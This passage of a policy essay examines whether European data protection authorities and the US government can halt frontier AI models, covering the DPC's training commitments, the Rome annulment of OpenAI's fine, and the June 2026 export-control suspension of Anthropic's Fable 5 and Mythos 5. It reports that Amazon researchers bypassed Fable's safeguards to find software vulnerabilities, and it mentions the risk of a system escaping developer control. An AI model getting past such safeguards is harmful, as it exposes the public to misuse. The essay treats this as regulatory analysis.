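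The Data Protection Commission (DPC) achieved more with other companies. On 4 December it announced that several of them, which it did not name, had planned to train models on data their agents extracted from private messages and had now promised not to. Several companies also made commitments about not training on especially sensitive data, such as health information, though the DPC said talks on this were continuing.

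This is probably the strongest evidence for supervision. The DPC says the talks took place "in recent weeks", so it seems to have obtained the commitments fairly quickly, and the companies dropped their plans before carrying them out. A later order would have had to deal with models already trained on people's private messages, including those of people who had never consented. The commitments also cover products from several companies, which a limitation order against a single developer could not have done.

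### Whether supervision slowed any model

None of these measures is known to have delayed a model's development or its release outside Europe. Bard was already available in most of the world when Google postponed its EU launch. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about five weeks into the pause, and Llama 4 in April 2025, before it began training on Europeans' posts. xAI released Grok-2 five days after X gave its undertaking to the High Court.

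The companies could carry on because they had plenty of other data. X, for instance, was still training Grok on its American users' posts by default in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). European posts may have helped the models with European languages and local knowledge, so losing them could have made the models somewhat worse without delaying them.

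The pause did delay a product in Europe. Meta blamed it for keeping its assistant, Meta AI, out of the EU, saying that without local data it could offer people there only a second-rate service. But Meta launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before the training on European posts began, and said it had not trained the underlying model on its EU users' data. The lack of that data evidently did not prevent a launch.

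The commitments of late 2026 are harder to judge. Real email and messages could be unusually valuable for training agents, because they show how people arrange meetings, settle disputes and get work done. Losing them might slow progress on agents more than losing public posts slowed progress on chatbots. But nobody outside the companies knows how much they had counted on this data, or whether they will still use similar data from elsewhere.

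A defender of supervision can fairly reply that the DPC wanted companies to handle Europeans' data properly, not to delay any model, and should be judged on that. This is a good defence of the DPC, but it makes the DPC's record weaker evidence that regulators can halt frontier AI. In that record, authorities often changed how a company used data but never persuaded one to stop building something.

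Its "before launch" also means before launch in Europe. When Google first approached the DPC about an EU release date for Bard, the model was finished and people elsewhere were using it. A regulator worried about a dangerous model would need to start talking to the developer much earlier, perhaps before training began. A developer with no product to sell yet would have less reason to take part.

Still, access to information like the DPC's would be useful to such a regulator. Companies show the DPC internal documents about products they have not yet released in Europe, mostly because they want a smooth launch in a large market. The same motive might persuade a developer to share safety test results, though a company that feared a ban would have more to lose by being candid than one that expected advice on its privacy notice.

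### Precedent and goodwill

The main criticism of supervision is that it settles individual cases without establishing what the law requires. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article praises the DPC's results with Meta and X, but distinguishes engagement that improves particular practices from formal enforcement that sets a precedent and shows other companies what the rules are. For example, the court struck out the X case once X had made its promise permanent, so no judge decided whether X had broken the law.

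The Meta case is similar. The DPC's year of talks shaped Meta's plan, but a ruling on whether the plan was lawful came only after a German consumer association sued in a Cologne court to stop the training. In May 2025 the court refused to stop it, finding on a preliminary view that the plan did not breach the GDPR.

Critics also argue that an agreement lasts only as long as the company wants it to. When Meta announced its pause, noyb pointed out that Meta had not changed its privacy policy, so nothing legally bound it to wait. The DPC's 2024 annual report describes one provider as having voluntarily paused its training plans, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025). This criticism applies less to X's undertaking, since breaking a promise to a court can have serious consequences, than to the commitments of December 2026. The public does not know which companies made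 those commitments, so journalists and privacy groups cannot hold a particular company to them.

The DPC replies that engaging with companies does not weaken its power to act against them. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* explains that supervision does not amount to approval of a company's product, and that the DPC can still investigate the company later. The inquiries into Google and X show that it is willing to do so. In its December 2026 statement, the DPC promised further action against the companies "where necessary".

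On precedent, the DPC can point out that it asked the European Data Protection Board for general guidance on AI training the day the X case ended. The resulting opinion gave every authority the same criteria to apply, and the DPC says companies therefore knew its advice reflected an agreed position across Europe. It also published its September 2026 review partly as guidance for other companies, and in December it stated flatly that training on private communications breaks the GDPR.

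These replies address the complaint about unclear rules better than the complaint about goodwill. Guidance tells a company what an authority thinks, but the company can still dispute it, and only a decision that survives in court settles the matter. X's conduct is also discouraging. Two years after promising the High Court that it would stop using one set of personal data, it was training on another set that the DPC considered seriously objectionable. This time a request from the DPC seems to have been enough to stop the training. X may have learned from the 2024 case to take such requests seriously, but it still did not ask the DPC before it started.

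## The view that enforcement does not last

Critics of European enforcement argue that most of it consists of announcements with little lasting effect. In their account, an authority opens an investigation or issues a fine, and a few years later a court has overturned it or the case has quietly stopped. The Cross-Border Data Forum counted only one final decision about the public launch of generative AI by March 2026, the Garante's €15 million fine on OpenAI, which a court in Rome had just annulled. The count is a little strict, since the Garante also fined Luka in 2025 over a chatbot that was on the market in early 2023, but one more fine barely weakens the critics' argument.

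A company that expects to win in court, or to outlast the regulator, has less reason to obey an order to halt a dangerous system. A halt that had to last for years would also face the kind of legal challenge that overturned the OpenAI fine.

### How the fine on OpenAI fell

In decision no. 755 of 2 November 2024, the Garante found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak, had trained on personal data without first settling on a legal basis, had given people inadequate information, and had no age check. It also found that OpenAI had never run the information campaign ordered in April 2023. Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

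OpenAI challenged the decision in the Tribunale di Roma, and filing the challenge automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine as well, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did that May. A single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction, and did not examine the others, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court's full reasoning became public on 28 May, PPC Land (2026) reported.

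The outcome depended on when OpenAI acquired a European base, and accounts of the case differ on the date because they confuse two events. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the DPC did not recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024, the date from which the judge counted. The Cross-Border Data Forum says OpenAI set the company up in February 2024, and one passage of the judgment also dates the subsidiary from then. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) attributes the gap to the GDPR's requirement that an "establishment" carry out real activity through stable arrangements, which registering a company does not satisfy.

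| Date | Event | Who had jurisdiction, on the court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | ChatGPT leak | Each national authority, in its own country |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates its Irish subsidiary | Each national authority |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante orders the temporary stop | Each national authority |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally charges OpenAI | Each national authority |
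| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the Irish establishment | The DPC, as lead authority |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI | The DPC, as lead authority |

The GDPR does not spell out what happens when a company gains a European base in the middle of a case. The judge turned to Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board, which the Board adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion is not binding law, but she treated it as an authoritative guide. Her argument goes like this:

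1. OpenAI's processing affected people in several countries, so if the company has a lead authority, that authority handles the case.
2. When a company sets up its main or only EU establishment during a case, the case moves to the authority of that country, which continues it in cooperation with the others.
3. Only a final decision fixes jurisdiction. A change before then moves the case, and a change afterwards makes no difference.
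4. The Garante had not reached a final decision by 15 February 2024, so it should have sent the case to Ireland and had no power to issue a fine that November.

The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully begun the sanction proceedings in January 2024. It lost them less than three weeks later.

### The argument about finished breaches

The Garante had anticipated the problem and split the case. It sent Ireland the file on breaches it considered continuing, and kept those it considered complete before 15 February 2024. In its view, the rules in force when a breach was completed should determine who can punish it, and at that time any national authority could. It also relied on a paragraph of Opinion 8/2019 in which the Board described the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches.

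The leak is the best example for the Garante's side. A company normally has 72 hours to report a leak to the authorities, so OpenAI's time ran out on about 23 March 2023, the day before it incorporated the Irish subsidiary. Its failure to report the leak was therefore complete almost eleven months before the DPC became lead authority.

The judge was not persuaded. "Mainly" does not mean "only", and she thought the Board had singled out continuing breaches because a company is more likely to move its base during a long one. The principle that an act is governed by the law of the time applies when the law changes, but here only the facts had changed. Her most practical objection was that a court would have to examine a breach in detail just to decide which authority could examine it. One case could also end up divided between several authorities, as this one had. She noted that other authorities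 with open cases against OpenAI had passed them to Ireland.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that whether a breach had ended should decide which authority can act. They point out that the court held that the Garante had lost jurisdiction over the case, but never showed how the DPC could have gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company having an establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment anywhere in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, no authority may be able to punish what OpenAI did before it had one. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice should settle the question.

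The judge's rule is easier to apply, and companies and authorities both benefit from knowing early which authority is in charge. But the Board chose the final decision as the cut-off partly to avoid cases in which no authority considers itself the lead, and the ruling may have created a very similar case. The Garante's reading was also less unusual than the judgment suggests. In April 2023 the Board set up a taskforce to coordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the taskforce said in a footnote to its May 2024 report that pending proceedings should go to the lead authority where the breaches were continuing. This does not settle what should happen to finished breaches, but the Garante made the same distinction.

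### What has become of the case

The Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. PPC Land described an appeal as still possible in early June 2026, and there has been no public report of one since. On its website, the Garante describes the decision as "temporarily removed", which may mean it hopes to have the decision restored or may just be cautious wording. The Court of Cassation has not been hostile to the Garante lately. imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) reports three rulings that should reduce unjustified challenges to the Garante's decisions. But the point it explains concerns how quickly the Garante must bring its charges, which would not help with the question of who had jurisdiction over OpenAI.

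Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has dealt with OpenAI mainly through supervision. The new inquiries listed in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) include one into X's use of data for AI training but none into OpenAI. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* notes that the DPC reviewed OpenAI's impact assessment before the EU launch of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for its user.

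The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports the outcome of one complaint that another authority passed to the DPC. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used in training. They were dissatisfied with the answer and complained to the Dutch authority in October. The DPC received the complaint in April 2024 and wrote to OpenAI that September.

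OpenAI replied that its training data was not indexed by person, so it could search for something specific like an email address but could not find every mention of someone. It had not found the complainant's address. It promised to filter their verified details out of future training runs. The complainant was still unhappy in October 2024 but did not answer the DPC's last letter, and the DPC recorded the complaint as resolved in May 2025, 19 months after it was made. The promise was useful to the complainant, but the DPC made no finding on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

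### Whether other companies could escape the same way

PPC Land calls OpenAI's route a "playbook" for developers from outside Europe, in which they launch without a European base, put up with any emergency measures, then open a subsidiary in a convenient country before any authority reaches a final decision. Christakis and Monga apply this to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and is under investigation by about a dozen authorities. If DeepSeek opened an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before an authority fined it, that fine and every other pending case would fall.

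There is no good evidence that OpenAI planned it this way. It incorporated the subsidiary four days after the leak, which looks suspicious, but PPC Land accepts that the timing may have been a coincidence. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

The route is also less attractive than it sounds. The establishment has to be real, and OpenAI waited almost eleven months between incorporation and recognition. A regulator that reached a final decision in that time would keep its case. The company also goes from facing some thirty authorities, each with power in one country, to facing a single authority whose decisions can apply across the EU. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million, 35 times the fine the Garante tried to impose on OpenAI.

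The gap described by Christakis and Monga concerns conduct that has ended, so it does not prevent a halt. A new lead authority may be unable to punish a company for what it did before it moved to that authority's country, but it can still order the company to stop what it is doing now. A developer could therefore use the playbook to avoid a fine for last year's launch but still face an order against the model it is running today. The risk for the regulator is delay, because the authority that knows the case best has to hand it to one that may have other priorities.

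### The emergency order did not fall with the fine

The Rome judgment did not affect the order that took ChatGPT offline in March 2023. OpenAI had asked the court to annul the penalties in decision no. 755, not the earlier order, which the Garante issued when every national authority had jurisdiction. Nothing in the judge's reasoning suggests that the Garante lacked the power to issue that order, but she did not endorse it or consider whether the situation had been urgent enough to justify it.

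The evidence that enforcement does not last is much stronger for punishments than for emergency stops. The stop lasted until the Garante chose to lift it, and OpenAI had changed its product years before winning in court.

Still, an order's effectiveness depends partly on the penalty for ignoring it. One of the breaches in decision no. 755 was OpenAI's failure to run the campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023, and the court threw out the penalty for that breach along with the rest of the decision. If OpenAI had instead ignored the order to stop processing, then on the judge's reasoning the Garante would have had to finish its case and impose the fine before 15 February 2024, or lose the power to do so.

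The Garante could not issue the same order against OpenAI today, because the DPC is now the lead authority. It could still stop ChatGPT's processing in Italy for up to three months under the urgency procedure, which the judge named as an exception to the lead authority's control. The Garante would have to send its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the Board and the European Commission, so it could hardly be as brief about the urgency as it was in 2023.

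Three months is plenty of time to ask the Board for a longer measure, but the Board may refuse, as it did in Hamburg's case against Facebook. If OpenAI defied the Italian order in the meantime, the DPC would probably have to impose the fine. The criminal penalties in Italy's privacy code might still apply, which would give the company's managers a reason to take the order seriously.

### The other investigations and fines

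The other national investigations of ChatGPT produced even less than Italy's. Spain's authority opened one in spring 2023, and the privacy group noyb complained in Austria a year later. Poland's authority opened one after Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained about false biographical details, and France's authority received at least five complaints. The taskforce's 2024 report gave only "preliminary views" and described the investigations as ongoing. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's article, an official from another country said shortly after the Italian fine that their own decision on OpenAI was ready, but no such decision had appeared by March 2026.

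The change of lead authority probably explains much of this. Authorities that sent their files to Dublin were following the rule the Rome court later applied, so it would be unfair to say they all lost their nerve. But four years after ChatGPT's launch, the public still has no ruling on how OpenAI trained the models behind it.

Courts have undone larger fines too. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the authority had not properly considered whether the company was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate. PPC Land, using figures from the firm Alliance Risk, reports that courts have annulled or companies are contesting about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. According to noyb, only 0.6% of the money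 from the DPC's big fines has been collected.

These figures are easy to misread, because the DPC cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and a contested fine may still stand. They show that a large company can delay paying for years, and perhaps that fines deter less than one would expect from the headlines. They provide little evidence about halts, because an appeal in Ireland does not automatically suspend an order to stop, although the High Court did suspend the one against TikTok.

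The recent Belgian case against an unnamed chatbot app is some evidence against this view. Acting on a complaint, the Autorité de protection des données ruled on the legal basis for training and backed its order with a daily penalty. The ChatGPT investigations never reached this kind of decision. The company had already rewritten part of its privacy policy during the proceedings, and the authority took this into account in choosing a reprimand and an order to comply. But the decision dates from 17 November 2026, and the company has 30 days to appeal and until about mid-March 2027 to comply, so nobody knows yet whether the order will last.

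The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has also continued enforcing. In July 2026, four months after losing in Rome, it fined Character Technologies, the US company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for breaches that included weak protection of minors and a delay in appointing an EU representative. The GDPR requires such a representative only of companies with no establishment in the EU, so Character Technologies was probably in the same position as OpenAI before February 2024, and the Garante could act without a lead authority.

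In November the Garante fined Meta €805 million, the largest penalty in its history, over a Facebook feature that looked through the photos on people's phones and suggested some to post. EconoTimes' *Italy Orders Facebook Gallery Changes, Fines Meta €805 Million* (2026) reports that the fine fell on Meta's Irish company, and that Meta has 60 days to turn the feature off by default and ask for separate consent. The Garante could bypass the DPC because it relied on the EU's separate ePrivacy rules, which cover access to information on people's devices and have no lead authority. Panetta, in *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*, stresses that authorities can enforce these rules in their own right. The rules would be useful against an AI agent that reads files on a phone, but of little use against a training run on web data.

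### Whether new deadlines would help

The EU's regulation on cross-border procedure is meant to speed up the slowest part of the system. From April 2027, lead authorities will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. Straightforward cases handled under a simplified procedure will have a 12-month limit. A dispute between authorities can add four and a half months, so a standard case with a dispute would take a little over a year and a half, compared with more than three years for the DPC's TikTok inquiry. If the DPC had opened an inquiry into ChatGPT's launch when it became lead authority, it would have finished by about the start of October 2025 on that schedule, or a year later with the full extension.

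That would be a real improvement, at least for cases that the lead authority wants to pursue. However, PPC Land reports a 2025 warning that the draft regulation would create about ten types of procedure and slow enforcement further. The deadlines would not have saved the Italian fine. Even if the standard 15 months had applied to the Garante, counted from its emergency order, its deadline would have been 30 June 2024, four and a half months after it lost jurisdiction. The deadlines also do not bind the courts, and the Rome court took more than a year to decide OpenAI's challenge.

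## The view that only a developer's home government can halt a model

None of the halts described so far stopped a model outside Europe. On this view, better deadlines or court rulings would not have changed that, because halting a model requires power over its developer, and data protection authorities have power only over a market.

This view rests on the developer's control of the servers that hold a model's files. A foreign regulator can threaten to close its market, but the developer can respond by leaving. The government of the country where the developer is based and holds its models has authority over its managers, staff and machines, and the developer cannot escape that authority by blocking the country's users. The main evidence for the view is the US order of 12 June 2026, which took two models made by the San Francisco company Anthropic offline worldwide in under five hours.

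### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters passed requests on risky subjects such as cybersecurity to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, mainly to defend against cyberattacks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

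On the Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government cited an unspecified national security threat and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but Anthropic left them up.

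Anthropic received the formal directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

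### Why an order about foreigners removed the models for everyone

The letter covered access by anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The letter did not order Anthropic to switch anything off, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models.

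Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Geoblocking could not help, because an internet address does not show whether someone in Ohio is a French citizen. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government apparently intended the worldwide halt. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him that the letter was coming. Amodei read it, realised that the models would have to go offline, and called back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Still, the halt was worldwide only because Anthropic had not already checked its users' passports. A developer that had done so could have obeyed the same letter and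 kept serving Americans.

### Whether the danger justified the order

The government's concern was that only Fable's safeguards kept a very strong hacking tool from the public, and that Amazon had got past them. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's account alongside Anthropic's. In the government's account, it asked the company to fix the flaw or pull the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the president's recent executive order on AI (*They screwed us*, 2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions a reported concern about unauthorised Chinese access.

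Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). An administration official responded to the complaint that rival models had similar abilities by saying that none of them reached Mythos's level.

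The letter gave no details of the threat, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The company tested the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every new frontier release because no developer's safeguards are perfect. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

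The public evidence mostly favours Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion to it. A group of cybersecurity experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. But the government has not published its own tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew something more, and an emergency power is not much use if it has to wait for proof. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real bypass, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked, and that the White House needs to be able to demand this if it has a good reason.

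Some observers suspected a worse motive, that the government was targeting Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted this speculation and said Commerce could end it by explaining the threat publicly. A halt is harder to defend if it looks like retaliation, whatever the actual reason for it.

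### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. The National Security Agency disagreed, as did the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Both wanted further fixes, the US official told Axios.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored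 Fable to users worldwide on 1 July.

Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risks of the models reaching the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* observed that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. The closest thing to a list of conditions is Anthropic's own account of what it had done and promised:

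- It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model.
- It will give government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
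- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is.

Of these, only the filter changed the product, and it made Fable more likely to refuse harmless coding requests. Anthropic's announcement mentions no change to the underlying model. The US government, unlike the Garante, feared an ability of the model itself, and the model still has that ability, though a better filter now restricts its use.

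### OpenAI's delayed release

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview for what it called "a small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government.

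OpenAI described the staggered rollout as a voluntary, short-term step and said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). CAISI did more testing, with OpenAI's technical experts on hand in Washington, and the model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted".

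The official was probably right about the law. The June executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements from August 2024. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic turn down a request and receive an order a few hours later. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

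Ireland's DPC works in much the same way, except that a statute sets out when it may go to court. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan complained that the American arrangement has no published criteria and no appeal, so the government can favour some companies over others. The delay was also mild, since approved customers could use GPT-5.6 throughout.

### The Italian and American halts side by side

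The table compares the order against Anthropic with the Garante's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023.

| | Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | About a day after the order | Under five hours after receipt |
| Reach | Users connecting from Italy | All users worldwide |
| Legal basis | Limitation order under Article 58(2)(f) GDPR | Licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act and export regulations |
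| Published reasons | A short public order listing the faults | None in the letter, which the press obtained; officials gave reasons afterwards |
| Right of appeal | To the Italian courts; OpenAI did not challenge the emergency order | No ordinary court review; a customer sued on narrower grounds |
| Conditions for restart | Nine published conditions, seven to be met before the return | No published list; agencies approved the new safeguards case by case |
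| Duration | Four weeks | Under 19 days; two weeks for selected US users of Mythos 5 |

The strongest evidence for this view is that the American halt was faster and reached much further than the Garante's, though it was also shorter. The Garante did better on everything that lets an outsider check whether a halt is justified. But this reduced its leverage somewhat, because OpenAI knew exactly how little it had to do to get the halt lifted, whereas Anthropic had to keep working until several agencies were satisfied.

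Neither government stopped a training run, and each left the company to choose how to comply.

### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if an item is at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce has often sent such "is informed" letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It normally keeps them secret and can issue them without the formal sign-off from other departments that an export licence involves.

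The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, Mayer Brown notes. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. A provision about military intelligence in a few countries is also an odd basis for denying Canadians access.

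There are also arguments for applying export controls to a frontier model. The export lawyer Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, because an answer that helped someone build or use a controlled hacking tool might itself count as "technology". But the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. Commerce could also argue that access amounts to a transfer because foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, though under the department's own rules a merely potential transfer does not count.

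The courts have not settled whether the order was lawful. Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the general statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to show, for example, that Commerce exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued that the order went beyond the Act and that the law protects the free flow of informational material. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, which probably left the court with little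 to decide. There is no public report of a ruling.

Congress has received only partial answers. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the order, and an explanation of how Fable differed from models that remained on sale (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An ethics watchdog has since sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

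The legal doubts may hardly matter in a short emergency, since the order was over before any judge could be expected to rule on it. They would matter a great deal for a year-long halt, which a court would probably have time to review.

### Whether it would work again

Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable when officials asked, and complied only when it received a legal order backed by penalties. That makes the case better evidence of government power than it would be if the company had agreed to the request. But Anthropic also had strong reasons not to fight the order. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, it relied on federal contracts, and it had said that governments ought to have a power of this kind. A single case like this is weak evidence of how well an order would work against a developer that hides what it is doing or decides to defy the order.

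The same letter might also achieve less next time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. This is sensible for businesses that don't want to lose their tools overnight. If developers adopt such controls, an order about foreign nationals will cut off only foreign nationals and leave the model running for some 300 million Americans. A government that wanted a worldwide halt would then need a law that explicitly provides for one.

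A developer's internal use of its models is the hardest case. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models until at least 26 June, and none of the European orders did anything comparable. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could even shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Yet American employees could lawfully have gone on running the models, using them to write code, or training their successors. That gap is tolerable to someone worried about misuse by the public, but it is most of the problem for someone worried about a system escaping its developer's control, and export law is poorly suited to closing it.

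A home government may also be reluctant to halt a model for long. Frontier developers bring it investment and military advantage. The Trump administration wanted to settle with Anthropic quickly, partly because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole US industry. A foreign regulator has less to lose from ordering a halt, but its order would reach much less far.

### Europe and China

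Europe has few developers near the frontier, and Mistral, in Paris, is the best known. If this view is right, European authorities can decide which American models people may use in Europe, but not whether those models run at all. In June 2026 European users lost access to Fable and then regained it, and no European authority had a formal part in those decisions. US organisations regained access to Mythos first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners when Fable came back.

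Its market still gives Europe some influence. A developer might change a model everywhere to avoid being shut out of the EU, much as OpenAI gave the rest of Europe the tools that the Garante had demanded for Italy. But closing the market would not stop someone elsewhere from using the model to attack Europeans, for example by targeting a hospital in Milan. Against that danger, European governments would have to persuade the US government to act, and the June episode suggests that it can do so within a day when it wants to.

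American power is also clearly limited. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the findings in Amazon's report, comes from Moonshot AI in Beijing, so an order to Anthropic did not affect it. The House members raised this problem when they asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained in public use. China's government could presumably stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from serving a model, but it might see no reason to do so at America's request. Moonshot has also published the weights of earlier Kimi models, and China's government could not take back the copies that people in other countries have downloaded.

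## The view that privacy law is aimed at the wrong danger

The US government stopped Fable 5 because officials feared what people could do with it. European data protection authorities have acted over privacy notices, age checks and the legal basis for training. Critics argue that the GDPR gives those authorities no power to act on a fear like the American one, since a model that could help someone shut down a power grid might still comply fully with data protection law.

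In premises, the argument goes like this:

1. An authority can restrict only the processing of personal data, and only if that processing has a link to the EU.
2. Catastrophic risk comes from what a system can do, such as breaking into computers or escaping its developer's control. A system can have these abilities with or without personal data and a link to Europe.
3. So some dangerous systems fall outside the law, and an authority can act against the others only if it happens to find a privacy fault.
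4. The power to halt is therefore missing where it matters most.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. The premises show that some dangerous systems would fall outside the GDPR, but this gap might seldom matter if nearly every frontier system processed Europeans' data. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much the GDPR covers in practice.

### When a trained model contains personal data

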